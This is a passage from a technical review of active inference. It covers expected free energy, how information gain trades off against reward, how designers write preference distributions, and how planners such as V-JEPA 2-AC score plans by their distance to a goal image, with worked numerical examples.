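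| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected free energy, G | 0.802 | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.741 |

The agent looks when λ = 1 and snacks when λ = 3. The normalising term ln Z appears in every column and cancels, so the choice depends only on whether 0.2λ exceeds 0.368, and the agent switches from looking to snacking at λ = 1.84.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) gives the general rule for weighing information against reward. Dividing the score by λ leaves the expected reward plus I/λ, so one nat of information is worth 1/λ units of reward. The value of λ therefore determines how much information counts relative to reward, although it makes no difference to the choice under expected score alone.

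Expected free energy is appealing partly because its logarithm puts desirability and information in the same unit, the nat. The designer still has to decide how much reward a nat of information should be worth, and does so by choosing λ, even without thinking of it as a choice about curiosity. With λ = 1, the agent in this example gives up a snack to learn about a prize it can't collect, since it never gets to open a box.

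### Does minimising free energy lead to curiosity?

The name "expected free energy" suggests a derivation. In active inference, perception works by minimising the variational free energy,

F = D(r(s)‖P(s)) − Σ r(s) ln P(o|s),

where r is the belief that the agent adjusts to fit an observation o, and P(s) is its belief beforehand. The KL divergence, called the complexity, charges the agent for changing its mind, while the other term rewards it for explaining the observation. F is never smaller than the surprise, −ln P(o), and it equals the surprise when r is the exact Bayesian belief.

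The usual argument is then that an agent that minimises free energy in everything it does must expect to choose plans that minimise free energy in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this argument doesn't lead to G. They keep the formula for F, average it over the observations the agent predicts, and call the result the "free energy of the future". Because complexity increases F, information gain increases the free energy of the future. In their account, an agent that minimises this quantity pursues its preferences while exploring as little as possible.

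They also show that G is the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so the drive to explore is present "by construction". The free energy of the future can't fall below the expected surprise under p*, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on that surprise. With exact beliefs, G can't rise above the expected surprise, which means a low G doesn't guarantee that the expected surprise is low. For example, with λ = 1, looking has a lower G than snacking even though its expected surprise is higher, at 1.170 against 0.970.

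The claim that the free energy of the future "actively discourages" exploration needs a qualification. If G equals that quantity minus the information gain, and also equals the negative expected log-preference minus the information gain, then the free energy of the future is just the negative expected log-preference, which neither rewards nor penalises information. The penalty appears when one instead splits the quantity into complexity and a preferred version of the sensor model, and holds the sensor part fixed. The main point still holds. In the example, an agent that minimises the free energy of the future snacks at every positive λ, so its curiosity has to come from somewhere else.

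Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative, the "free energy of the expected future". It is the KL divergence between the states and observations the agent predicts and those it desires. It contains the same information-gain term as G and becomes the ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives, so one objective can serve both perception and planning. It also has an extra term that draws the agent towards states with unpredictable observations, which Millidge and colleagues count as additional exploration.

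That extra term exactly cancels the ambiguity, so with exact beliefs the rule reduces to D(q(o)‖p*(o)), which is distribution matching. An agent that follows this rule looks at the cue until λ reaches 3.47. It would do the same with a broken cue that pointed to a random box, because both cues are equally unpredictable. Under G, a broken cue has an information gain of zero and the agent snacks. The alternative has a cleaner derivation but is worse at distinguishing learning from noise than the formula it replaces.

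Their criticism is about where G comes from, and they say explicitly that it isn't an argument against using G. They leave open which objective, if any, the free energy principle requires, and note that the continuous-time version of the theory might give a different answer.

### Preferences that the sensor can't produce

Some derivations of G use preferences over hidden states as well as over observations. The two have to fit together. If the agent wants the room to be warm with probability p*(s), and its thermometer works as the sensor model describes, then

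p*(o) = Σ_s P(o|s) p*(s).

With a thermometer that is right nine times in ten, even a permanently warm room produces only 90% "warm" readings, so no distribution over states can produce 99%. Solving the equation for p*(warm reading) = 0.99 gives the warm state a probability of 1.11 and the cold state a probability of −0.11. Champion and colleagues give an example with a weaker sensor that is right 60% of the time and a preference of 80/20, where the "probabilities" of the two states are 2 and −1.

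In the room, the preference of 0.8 for "warm" readings is consistent because it corresponds to a preference of 0.875 for a warm room. But the preference for "warm" readings can't exceed 0.9, so λ can't exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. Sensor quality therefore limits the preference strength, which is a problem if the designer wanted a high λ to keep the agent from seeking information. In a revised version of their paper, Champion and colleagues stress that the restriction applies only when an agent needs both kinds of preference. If a designer writes preferences over observations alone, they can choose any distribution and the planner will still work.

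Replacing the risk over observations in G with a risk over states, D(q(s)‖p*(s)), gives another version of expected free energy, which is never smaller than G. Champion and colleagues find a justification for the state version in the literature, starting from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred states. For the observation version, G, they find only the intuitive appeal of its terms. Yet people usually cite the observation version, which equals expected log-preference plus information gain, to explain curiosity.

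They leave open whether the two versions lead to different behaviour, but a small example shows that the versions can. Suppose one plan keeps the room warm all the time and another keeps it warm 70% of the time, and the thermometer and preferences are the same for both. The plans have equal ambiguity, so only their risk affects the choice. When risk is measured over observations, it is 0.037 for constant warmth and 0.053 for the other plan, so the agent chooses constant warmth. When risk is measured over states, the figures are 0.134 and 0.106, so the agent chooses the 70% plan.

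Friston and colleagues offer a different defence, based on the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuations. In such a system the sensors lose almost no information, and all the versions coincide. But the ambiguity is then zero, and G is only distribution matching. Friston and colleagues keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents seek situations with little sensory noise. Wei notes that whether real environments satisfy the assumptions behind this derivation is an open question.

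### Planning as variational inference

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, try to close the gap between perception and planning from the other side. They keep the variational free energy as the only objective and change the model. Besides the agent's predictions and its preferences over states, the model includes "epistemic priors", which are extra weights in favour of certain futures:

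- plans get more weight if they could lead to many different states;
- states get more weight if their observations are predictable;
- combinations of states and observations get more weight if they would teach the agent about fixed but unknown features of its environment, such as which arm of a maze holds a reward.

Minimising the variational free energy of this enlarged model is the same as minimising the expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity term, which penalises departures from the model's original predictions. The resulting probability of a plan falls exponentially with the sum of its expected free energy and its complexity.

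With this approach, a standard optimiser can adjust beliefs about states, observations and actions together, whereas earlier planners often needed a special search procedure. The conflict between sensor and preferences also doesn't arise, because the preferences are over states. But the derivation doesn't explain why an agent should be curious. The epistemic priors depend on the beliefs the agent is trying to compute, so they aren't priors in the usual sense of being fixed in advance. Nuijten and colleagues chose them because they yield expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues' complaint therefore applies again, because Nuijten and colleagues put the information-seeking in themselves, this time in the model instead of the objective.

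In their experiments, the priors helped in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that reveals which arm. The agent with epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes, while two versions without the full set of priors never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. In a larger task, where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the priors made no difference. The agent with the priors and a version with only a correction against assuming good luck both succeeded in 89% of episodes. The agent came across the key and door while moving around, so it didn't need a detour to find them.

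The T-maze comparison leaves out an important competitor, a planner that maximises only reward but takes into account how the cue will change its later choice. This planner would also go to the cue, because choosing an arm blindly has an expected reward of 0 and choosing after seeing the cue has a reward of 1. So the experiment shows that a planner needs an information bonus if it can't foresee how it will use the information.

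### Information as a means to reward

The POMDP calculation in the background section already accounts for the value of information, without a separate term for it in the score. It counts an observation as valuable if it leads to better actions. An agent that carries out this calculation in full is called Bayes-optimal.

Suppose the agent with the two boxes has a second hour, in which it opens one of them. The prize gives a reward of R and the empty box gives 0. If the agent looks first, it finds the prize with probability 0.9 and expects 0.9R. If it snacks first, it expects 0.2 + 0.5R. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore looks if R is greater than 0.5. The cue is worth 0.4R, the difference in expected reward between choosing with it and without it. A perfect cue would be worth 0.5R. The value is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Wei traces this definition of the value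 of information to the decision theorist Ronald Howard, who in 1966 measured it by what someone would pay a clairvoyant to remove their uncertainty.

The 0.368 nats do not depend on how much the prize is worth. Expected free energy rewards the agent for those nats directly, while their value to a Bayes-optimal agent depends on R.

### Planning with and without foreseen belief updates

Bayes-optimal planning takes a lot of computation because every possible observation leads to a different belief, and the agent has to plan from each one. A simpler planner predicts one average belief for each future step and scores a fixed sequence of actions against it. Control engineers call this open-loop planning. Wei shows that the standard form of expected free energy works this way. The agent updates its beliefs when observations arrive, but its planning doesn't account for those updates.

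In the two-hour example, an open-loop planner assumes that it will still have even odds of finding the prize after looking. Without an information bonus, looking then opening scores 0.5R, while snacking then opening scores 0.2 + 0.5R, so the planner always snacks, however valuable the prize is.

The planner also snacks under a different approximation, known as QMDP, which assumes that the planner will know the true state from the next step onwards. It expects the full R after either action, so looking seems unnecessary. Wei points out that expected free energy produces a planner of this type after a seemingly small change in its definition, from separate distributions for each future step to a joint distribution over the whole sequence.

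Adding the information gain to an open-loop score makes looking a possible choice again. Opening a box also reveals where the prize was, but the open-loop planner gives both plans equal credit for this information. The switch therefore stays at λ = 1.84 regardless of R. The table shows what each agent does in the first hour.

| Prize R and preference strength λ | Bayes-optimal | Open-loop, reward only | Open-loop, with information gain | Foreseen updates, with information gain |
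|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, λ = 1 | Look | Snack | Look | Look |
| R = 1, λ = 3 | Look | Snack | Snack | Look |
| R = 0.1, λ = 1 | Snack | Snack | Look | Snack |
| R = 0.1, λ = 3 | Snack | Snack | Snack | Snack |

With information gain, the open-loop agent chooses correctly in two of the four cases, the same number as without it. When λ = 3, it misses a cue worth 0.4, and when λ = 1, it gives up a snack worth 0.2 for a cue worth 0.04.

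The last column describes an agent that foresees its belief updates and also values information, as in sophisticated inference, a later form of active inference. It agrees with the Bayes-optimal agent throughout because, in this example, opening a box reveals everything about the prize. The agent therefore gains ln 2 nats of information in total whether or not it looks first, and the information terms cancel.

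Open-loop planning also overcounts information gain. Suppose there are no boxes to open and the agent can look in both hours. The plan to look twice is credited with 0.368 nats per look, or 0.736 in total, which is more than the agent's initial uncertainty of 0.693 nats. A second look from a belief of 90/10 gains only 0.146 nats. With λ = 1, the open-loop agent plans to look twice, but after seeing the first cue and replanning, it has a snack instead.

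Nuijten and colleagues compared three planners in a maze where moves can fail. An agent can take a safe reward of 0.33 or aim for one of two goal squares, where the right one gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −1. A cue reveals the right goal, but on leaving the cue the agent lands on a random square, so no fixed sequence of moves reliably reaches the goal from there. The standard open-loop planner visited the cue in 66% of episodes and reached the right goal in 61%. Sophisticated inference always visited the cue and reached the right goal in 94%. Their own method, which plans a separate response to each state, succeeded in all 200 episodes. All three planners had a term for information, so the difference in success comes from how they planned.

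### Wei's bound

Wei asks how much reward an agent loses by using expected free energy instead of Bayes-optimal planning. The starting point is a limit on the value of foreseeing an observation. In a problem that continues indefinitely, with rewards no larger than R_max in size and a discount factor γ, the benefit is at most

R_max √(2I) / (1 − γ).

When only one decision remains, the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out. For the cue and the boxes, the limit is then 0.86R and the actual value is 0.4R. The limit implies that an observation with no information gain has no value, which gives some support to using I as a stand-in. But an observation with a large information gain can still be worthless, because the limit is only an upper one.

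The main theorem compares open-loop agents with and without the information bonus. Both update their beliefs as they go. Their losses relative to the Bayes-optimal agent satisfy

loss without bonus ≤ A + (C + 1) γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

loss with bonus ≤ A + (C + 1) γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)² − (C + 1) ε / (1 − γ).

A measures how much the agents misjudge the Bayes-optimal agent's actions. C bounds how much more often they reach any combination of belief and action than the Bayes-optimal agent does. ε is the Bayes-optimal agent's average information gain per step. The bonus subtracts a term that grows with the information available.

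The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, preferences must be strong enough that, on average, an observation improves the agent's prospects of reward by more than it reduces the information left to gain. Second, the agent with the bonus must judge the Bayes-optimal agent's actions at least as well as the agent without it does. Third, every action must bring at least 2 nats of information. Wei calls these assumptions conservative and says the third is partly there for numerical reasons, because √(2I) is no larger than I only when I is at least 2 nats.

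The 2-nat requirement is strict. An agent can't gain more information than the natural logarithm of the number of hidden states, so it can gain at most 0.69 nats in a problem with two states, and it needs at least eight states to gain 2 nats. The agent must also gain this much at every step, which rules out any problem where it learns the state and then acts on it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the T-maze or the boxes.

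Even where the theorem applies, it compares upper limits on the losses, not the losses themselves. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, and the smallest values the assumptions allow (A = 0, C = 1 and ε = 2), the limit is 39,600 without the bonus and 39,200 with it. But with rewards between −1 and 1, no agent can lose more than 200. The bounds, which Wei acknowledges are worst-case estimates, show where an information bonus enters the mathematics, but for these values they don't establish that the bonus helps.

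### Weak preferences and distraction

Wei also warns that an agent with weak preferences may be "distracted" from its task by information. This can happen because the bonus rewards the agent for becoming certain, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent benefits from being certain, since certainty leads to better actions. The bonus is therefore largest when the agent is ignorant. Looking at the cue adds 0.368 nats if the agent starts at even odds, but only 0.146 if it starts at 90/10. An alternative called active sensing rewards the agent for holding a precise belief, regardless of how it formed that belief. Wei suggests such an agent may be easier to keep on task.

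If the prize stays put, the distraction is limited because there are only 0.693 nats to gain. But if someone moves the prize to a random box every hour and the agent never gets to open one, looking brings 0.368 nats every hour without end. With λ = 1, the agent looks forever and never eats. Foreseeing its belief updates doesn't help, because each hour's information is new. Wei makes the same point about sophisticated inference, noting that it treats reward exactly as Bayes-optimal planning does but that its information term makes the two differ.

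Wei suggests making preferences strong enough for reward to outweigh information over the whole task. The strength required depends on what else the agent can learn. If the room also has a screen that shows ten fresh coin tosses, and the designer's model treats the tosses as part of the hidden state, watching the screen yields 6.93 nats of information. The snack is then more attractive than the screen only if λ is above 34.7. But an open-loop agent with a λ above 1.84 ignores the cue even when it could open a box afterwards and the prize is worth 1, so no single λ makes that agent consult the cue and ignore the screen.

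## Writing preferences by hand

In most active-inference agents, a designer writes the preference distribution by hand before the agent starts. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid little attention to how designers should do this. The designer has to decide what the preferences are about, how steeply they decrease for outcomes further from the best one, whether they change from step to step, and which sensors they cover.

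### Categorical and Gaussian preferences

If a sensor has a short list of possible readings, the designer can write a probability beside each one. This is a categorical distribution. If c(o) is the number beside reading o, then

ln p*(o) = ln c(o), with the numbers c(o) adding up to one.

*Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2021) illustrates this with an agent called Bob, who can feel either fed or hungry. If Bob's designer writes 0.9 for "fed" and 0.1 for "hungry", feeling hungry scores ln 9, or 2.2 nats, below feeling fed. Champion and colleagues describe the values 1 and 0 as an extreme preference for feeling fed. A zero can make plans impossible to compare, as it did with the thermometer, so the designer needs a small number instead and must choose how small. With 0.01 for "hungry" the gap is 4.6 nats, and with 0.0001 it is 9.2.

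If the sensor gives a number on a continuous scale, the designer can use a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with a set point m and a width σ:

ln p*(o) = −(o − m)²/(2σ²) − ln(σ√(2π)).

The last term is the same for every reading, so the penalty for a miss is (o − m)²/(2σ²). Suppose the thermometer in the room now shows degrees, and the owner wants 20°C with a tolerance of 1°. The penalty is 0.5 nats for a reading 1° off, 2 nats for 2° off, and 4.5 nats for 3° off. Doubling the tolerance divides each penalty by four. In the exponential link, the reward is −(o − m)² and the preference strength λ is 1/(2σ²), so a narrower tolerance means a stronger preference.

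With several sensors, the widths also determine how the agent weighs a miss on one against a miss on another. If the owner tolerates 1° of temperature and 10 percentage points of humidity, a miss of 2° lowers the score as much as a miss of 20 points. However, a Gaussian has no range within which all values score the same, and equal misses toward cold and heat lower the score equally. An owner who minds cold more than heat needs another shape, such as a categorical distribution over one-degree bands.

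What the tolerance means depends on the decision rule. Suppose a plan is predicted to give readings with mean μ and standard deviation s. Its expected log-preference is

−[(μ − m)² + s²]/(2σ²) − ln(σ√(2π)),

which is highest when the readings stay exactly at the set point. The KL divergence that a matching agent minimises is

ln(σ/s) + [(μ − m)² + s²]/(2σ²) − 1/2,

which is zero only when s equals σ. With a set point of 20° and a width of 1°, readings that vary by 0.1° around 20° have a divergence of 1.81, and readings that vary by 1° have a divergence of 0. The owner meant to say that an error of 1° is acceptable, but a matching agent would try to produce errors of that size.

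### Observations, hidden states and rewards

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) surveys what designers attach preferences to. Preferences over observations are easy to write for a thermometer but hard to satisfy when each observation has very many dimensions, as a camera image does. Preferences over hidden states avoid this problem, but the designer has to know in advance what the agent's states mean, which is difficult if the agent learns its own internal representation. If the agent is given some preferred observations, it can instead use its model to infer the corresponding states.

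A designer can also treat the reward as something the agent observes. As Torresan and colleagues put it, each observation then consists of an ordinary reading and a reward. The preference distribution covers only the reward, and the agent learns to predict it like any other sensor signal. According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, this lets researchers reuse the reward functions of existing reinforcement-learning environments, with the largest reward as the preferred observation. They caution that rewards are not naturally available and that this approach works well only in well-engineered environments. (Agents can also learn preferences from experience or demonstrations.)

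The shape of the preference over rewards also affects the agent's behaviour. The exponential link makes the agent maximise expected reward, but a Gaussian centred on the largest reward makes it averse to risk. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the Gaussian is centred on 1. A guaranteed reward of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.125/σ². A gamble between 0 and 1 at even odds has the same expected reward but an expected penalty of 0.25/σ², so the agent avoids the gamble. The designer also has to know the largest reward, because the agent would penalise an unexpected reward of 2 as much as a reward of 0.

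### Hard, soft and time-dependent goals

Torresan and colleagues distinguish hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, from soft goals, which spread it over several. They also distinguish using one distribution throughout from writing a different one for each time step. They call the second option goal shaping, and it gives the agent a series of intermediate goals that lead to the final one. They compare hard and soft goals to sparse and dense rewards in reinforcement learning, and goal shaping to reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for progress.

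The test of all four combinations used a 3×3 grid with no obstacles. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It could see which square it was on, and its moves always worked, but it had to learn where each move led. It kept no record of its actions, so it had to infer them from the squares it had visited. The soft goals gave more probability to squares fewer moves from the goal.

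An episode had five steps, counting the start, so an agent could make four moves. With four options for each move, there were 4⁴ = 256 possible plans. Only six reached the goal, one for each order of two moves down and two to the right. Torresan and colleagues trained 10 agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All 10 agents succeeded in every episode from the 8th onwards |
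| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, and below 100% in several episodes even after the 17th |
| Soft, final goal only | At the goal 15% of the time |
| Hard, final goal only | At the goal 14.2% of the time |

If the last two figures count time steps, even a perfect agent would score only 20%, because it would reach the goal on the last of five steps. The figures would then correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. In both groups without intermediate goals, success dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents succeeding in most later episodes.

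The agents with hard intermediate goals settled on one of the six routes, so they learned less about where other moves led. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might make them more robust if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

### Why a failing plan can score best

For agents without intermediate goals, some plans that failed to reach the goal scored better than plans that succeeded. The score included a bonus for learning about the effects of moves, but its largest component was risk, measured over states and summed over future steps.

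A simplified calculation shows how a hard goal can favor an untried plan over a route known to succeed. Suppose the goal gives the target square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. An agent that knows a successful route predicts with certainty that it will be on other squares for the first three moves, which adds 4.61 nats of risk per move, and on the target after the fourth, which adds 0.08. The total risk is 13.9 nats. If the agent has never tried some other plan and considers all nine squares equally likely after every move, that plan's risk is only 1.91 nats per move, or 7.6 in total. The untried plan scores better because the agent doesn't know where it leads.

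The table gives the same calculation for other preferences. In the two soft cases, the probability of a square falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) or e² (about 7.4) for each extra move between it and the goal.

| Preferences | Risk of a known, successful route | Risk of an untried plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, final goal only | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Hard, with intermediate goals along the route | 0.3 | 7.6 |
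| Soft, final goal only, factor e | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Soft, final goal only, factor e² | 13.1 | 8.4 |

Intermediate goals solve the problem because the known route now satisfies a preference at every step. Torresan and colleagues also recommend soft goals to limit the effect, but in this calculation, whether they limit it depends on how soft they are. The untried plan's advantage is 6.3 nats with the hard goal, 4.8 with the steeper soft goal and 6.8 with the gentler one. With completely flat preferences, it would be 8.8.

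The cause is the bonus for unpredictability in distribution matching. Under expected log-preference alone, with the hard final goal, the known route scores −13.9 and the untried plan −16.4, so the agent would rank them correctly. The bonus is still useful because, as Torresan and colleagues note, it leads the agent to try unfamiliar action sequences, which removes the uncertainty that made them look attractive.

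Soft intermediate goals spread the preference over several positions at each step, but an agent whose moves always work will be on one particular square. No plan can therefore match the preferences, and successful and failing plans all had risks between 2 and 4, with no clear separation.

The agents still acted well most of the time, for two reasons. First, the probability of a plan depended both on its score and on how well it fitted the agents' model and observations. This second factor counted against plans with very uncertain results. Second, the agents added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with the same move and made the move with the highest total, rather than following the single most probable plan.

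Suppose the most probable plan starts with "up" and fails. It has a probability of 0.10, and each of the six successful plans has 0.08. Three of the successful plans start with "right" and three with "down", which gives each of those moves 0.24. If the other plans divide the remaining 0.42 equally among the four moves, "right" and "down" each total 0.345 and "up" totals 0.205. The agent therefore makes a correct move even though its most probable plan fails. When the agents did fail, the wrong moves were only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

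The test used a grid of nine squares, agents that could see their position, and only 10 agents of each kind, so the difference between 15% and 14.2% is weak evidence about whether soft or hard goals are better. The success of hard intermediate goals is also unsurprising, because the designer had already solved the maze and written down the solution, which often isn't possible in a larger task. The failure of the scoring rule is more useful to know about, because it comes from the form of the KL divergence and could occur in an environment of any size.

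### Leaving a channel out

An agent usually has several sensory channels, and its designer may care about only some of them. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2022) lets the designer divide the channels into groups and write a preference distribution for each group. In the paper's test task, the agent has to move squares to the bottom left corner of an image, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom right. Separate preferences for shape and position can't express this, because the best position would then be the same for every shape. The designer has to put shape and position in one group and write a preference for each combination.

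If the designer has no preference about a channel, the paper's method sets p* for that channel equal to whatever the agent predicts. The KL divergence is then zero for every plan. The paper describes this as "liking whatever we predict will happen".

Giving every reading in the channel the same probability works under expected log-preference, but a matching agent would then seek variety in the channel, as it did in the dark-room example. Setting p* to the prediction prevents this side effect.

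But the method of Champion and colleagues has a side effect of its own, because their score still includes the ambiguity of every channel. For example, the cue that points to the correct box nine times in ten could have a separate channel that shows "left" or "right" when the agent looks and stays blank otherwise. The table shows what this channel adds to expected free energy, which the agent minimises.

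| How the designer writes "no preference" | Looking at the cue | Not looking |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all three readings | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| The agent's own prediction | 0.33 | 0 |

Looking is better by 0.37 nats, exactly the information gain, when the preference assigns equal probabilities, but worse by 0.33 nats, the ambiguity of the cue, when the preference is the agent's own prediction. The second version gives the agent a reason to avoid the cue because it removes the entropy that the first version rewards and keeps only the penalty for noise. A designer who wants the agent to consult a channel for information should therefore not use the agent's own prediction as the preference for that channel.

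### A preference on one channel in a Pong-like game

*JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, October 2026) describes an agent with a preference on only one of its four channels. The agent slides a bat sideways to meet a falling ball. It observes two coordinates for the ball, one for the bat, and a collision signal that rises smoothly as the bat and ball come together. The preference is a Gaussian on the collision signal with a set point of 1.

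The signal peaks near 0.5 even at perfect contact, so the agent can never reach its set point. This does no harm because the agent only compares plans. The penalty is 0.125/σ² for a signal of 0.5 and 0.5/σ² for a signal of 0, so contact still scores better.

Kaul and colleagues explain that the width of the Gaussian controls how strongly the agent prefers a collision. But in their main experiments, the agent scores plans only by expected log-preference and always chooses the best-scoring plan it has sampled, so the width can't change the choice, just as λ couldn't under expected score alone. The width can matter in a separate demonstration, where the score also includes information gain and the agent has to learn about hidden friction that slows its bat.

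In the three scenarios of the main experiments, a ball fell straight down at a constant speed, straight down at an unknown speed, or at an angle of 35° at an unknown speed. The agents faced eight noise conditions in each scenario, with 30 trials per setting. They considered 100 to 400 random plans at a time and looked up to 100 steps ahead, or about 1.7 seconds.

Agents that looked further ahead caught the ball more often, particularly in the hardest scenario. This fits the form of the preference, because the collision signal is practically zero while the ball is far away, whatever the bat does, so an agent that looks only a few steps ahead has no basis for choosing one action over another. Kaul and colleagues also report that, as noise increased, the agents with long horizons and enough plans held up better than a simple controller that calculated the landing point and steered towards it.

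Another version of the agent estimated the four channels from an image. With clean 16×16-pixel images, it caught the ball in 93%, 100% and 83% of trials in the three scenarios. When random black and white specks covered 5% of the image, the rates fell to 33%, 33% and 10%. The preference was the same throughout, so the drop came from perception. Kaul and colleagues attribute it to a neural network that had not been trained on such strong noise.

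### Preferences that follow bodily needs

A fixed preference for food makes little sense for an agent that has just eaten. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (October 2026), Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues tested a rule that rewrites the agent's preferences at every step according to its estimate of its own needs. The agent lives on a 6×6 grid with one food square and one water square. Its hunger and thirst levels start at a maximum of 10 and fall by one per step. Drinking restores the thirst level but puts the agent under water, where it loses oxygen. The agent dies if its hunger, thirst or oxygen level gets too low.

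Before normalisation, the log-preference for food is 15 minus the estimated hunger level, and the log-preference for water is 15 minus the estimated thirst level. An agent with a hunger level of 2 and a thirst level of 10 gives food a score of 13 and water a score of 5, so its preference distribution favours food by e⁸, or about 3,000 to one. If either need becomes critical, the rule also gives the alternatives a score of −500. The rule does not cover oxygen, because oxygen has no square of its own and recovers on land. A set point for the oxygen level would cover it, but the preferences are about squares on the grid rather than the body.

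Grimbly and colleagues compared this rule with a change to the agent's perception. Normally, the agent's bodily signal for each level is correct with probability 0.65. The change raises that probability to 0.9 for the most urgent need and lowers it to 0.525 for the other two. They tested the rule and the perception change, separately and together, on 11 layouts of food and water with eight random seeds each. Each run had 20 episodes of 120 steps.

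| Condition | Share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Fixed preferences, equal precision | 0.56 |
| Preferences follow needs | 0.67 |
| Precision follows needs | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The improvement from changing preferences alone was uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.27. The effect seemed to depend on the layout. Survival rose by 0.36 on the five layouts where the ordinary agent did worst, and fell by 0.11 on the other six. Since Grimbly and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, they fixed an analysis in advance and then tested the pattern on 72 new layouts.

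The pattern did not hold. Changing preferences made almost no difference on the 24 hardest layouts (−0.008, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.016), but the benefit was 0.059 on the middle 24 and 0.190 on the easiest 24. The average benefit over all 72 layouts was 0.080. Combining the two changes improved survival by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The planner's horizon may explain why results didn't improve on the difficult layouts. The agent looks only three steps ahead, so a stronger preference for food can't influence its plans until food is within three moves. On 51 of the 72 layouts, the ordinary agent typically survived only about 10 of the 120 steps in the trial runs used to rank difficulty. Grimbly and colleagues separated these layouts partly by how far away the food and water were.

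Changing the preferences also affected what the agent learned about its body, just as intermediate goals had affected what Torresan and colleagues' agents learned about the grid. With the changed preferences, the agent kept its most urgent need further from the lethal limit and so experienced fewer levels of hunger and thirst. Its model of how the body signals those needs was slightly better for the levels it visited but worse on average across all levels, because it had little experience of the others.

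## Scoring by distance to a goal image

Nobody can assign a probability to every possible camera image, so many robot planners instead use a picture of the desired outcome, supplied by the designer. A plan scores well if the agent predicts that it will end in a scene similar to the picture. The designer can then specify a new task by changing the picture, without writing a new reward function.

The goal image plays the same role as the set point of a Gaussian preference. What remains is to choose the distance.

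### From pixels to representations

The simplest distance is the sum of squared pixel differences between the predicted image and the goal image. Suppose the goal image shows a dark block on a pale table. The block covers 4×4 pixels, and its brightness differs from the table's by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a plan leaves the block in the wrong place, 16 pixels are too pale and 16 are too dark, so the distance is 32 × 0.8² = 20.5. Another plan puts the block in the right place, but a shadow darkens a 20×20 patch of table by 0.3. Its distance is 400 × 0.3² = 36, so the agent prefers the plan that misplaces the block.

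Pixel distance also gives little guidance on the way to the goal. Once the block no longer overlaps its target, the distance is 20.5 whether the block is 5 pixels away or 50. Another problem is that large objects, such as the robot's own arm, dominate the comparison, for which *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work.

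Most recent planners therefore compare images after encoding them with a neural network, called an encoder, that turns each image into a list of numbers called its representation (or embedding, or latent). The planner also predicts future representations directly, so it doesn't have to generate images of the future scene.

One way to train such an encoder is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. During training, the network receives part of an image or video and predicts the representation of the hidden part. The representation can leave out details that are impossible to foresee, such as the position of every blade of grass. If the network gave every image the same representation, its predictions would be perfect, but every plan would be at distance zero from every goal. Training methods for JEPAs include safeguards against this collapse.

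### V-JEPA 2-AC

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder of this type on more than a million hours of internet video. Such video doesn't record which actions caused which changes, so they then froze the encoder and trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of footage of a robot arm. The footage came with the position, orientation and gripper opening of the arm in each frame, but no rewards and no record of which attempts had succeeded. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), plans as follows:

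1. It encodes the current camera frame and the goal image. Each becomes a 16×16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, or about 360,000 numbers in total.
2. It takes a candidate sequence of T actions and predicts the representation of the scene after the last one.
3. It computes the L1 distance between this prediction and the representation of the goal, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers.
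4. It searches for the sequence with the smallest distance, using the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples sequences near the best ones found so far.
5. It carries out the first action, takes a new frame and starts again.

In symbols, the planner minimises

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where z and z_g are the representations of the current frame and the goal, s is the state of the arm, and P is the predictor.

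In one test, reaching the goal required a movement of 10 cm, but the distance to the goal image was smallest for a movement of about 5 cm in the same direction. Such an error does little harm when the robot replans after each action, because it can move the rest of the way later. In three reaching tasks, the arm got within 4 cm of its goal.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations. In the second laboratory only, they also compared it with a planner based on Cosmos, a model that generates video. The table gives success rates over ten trials per laboratory.

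| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
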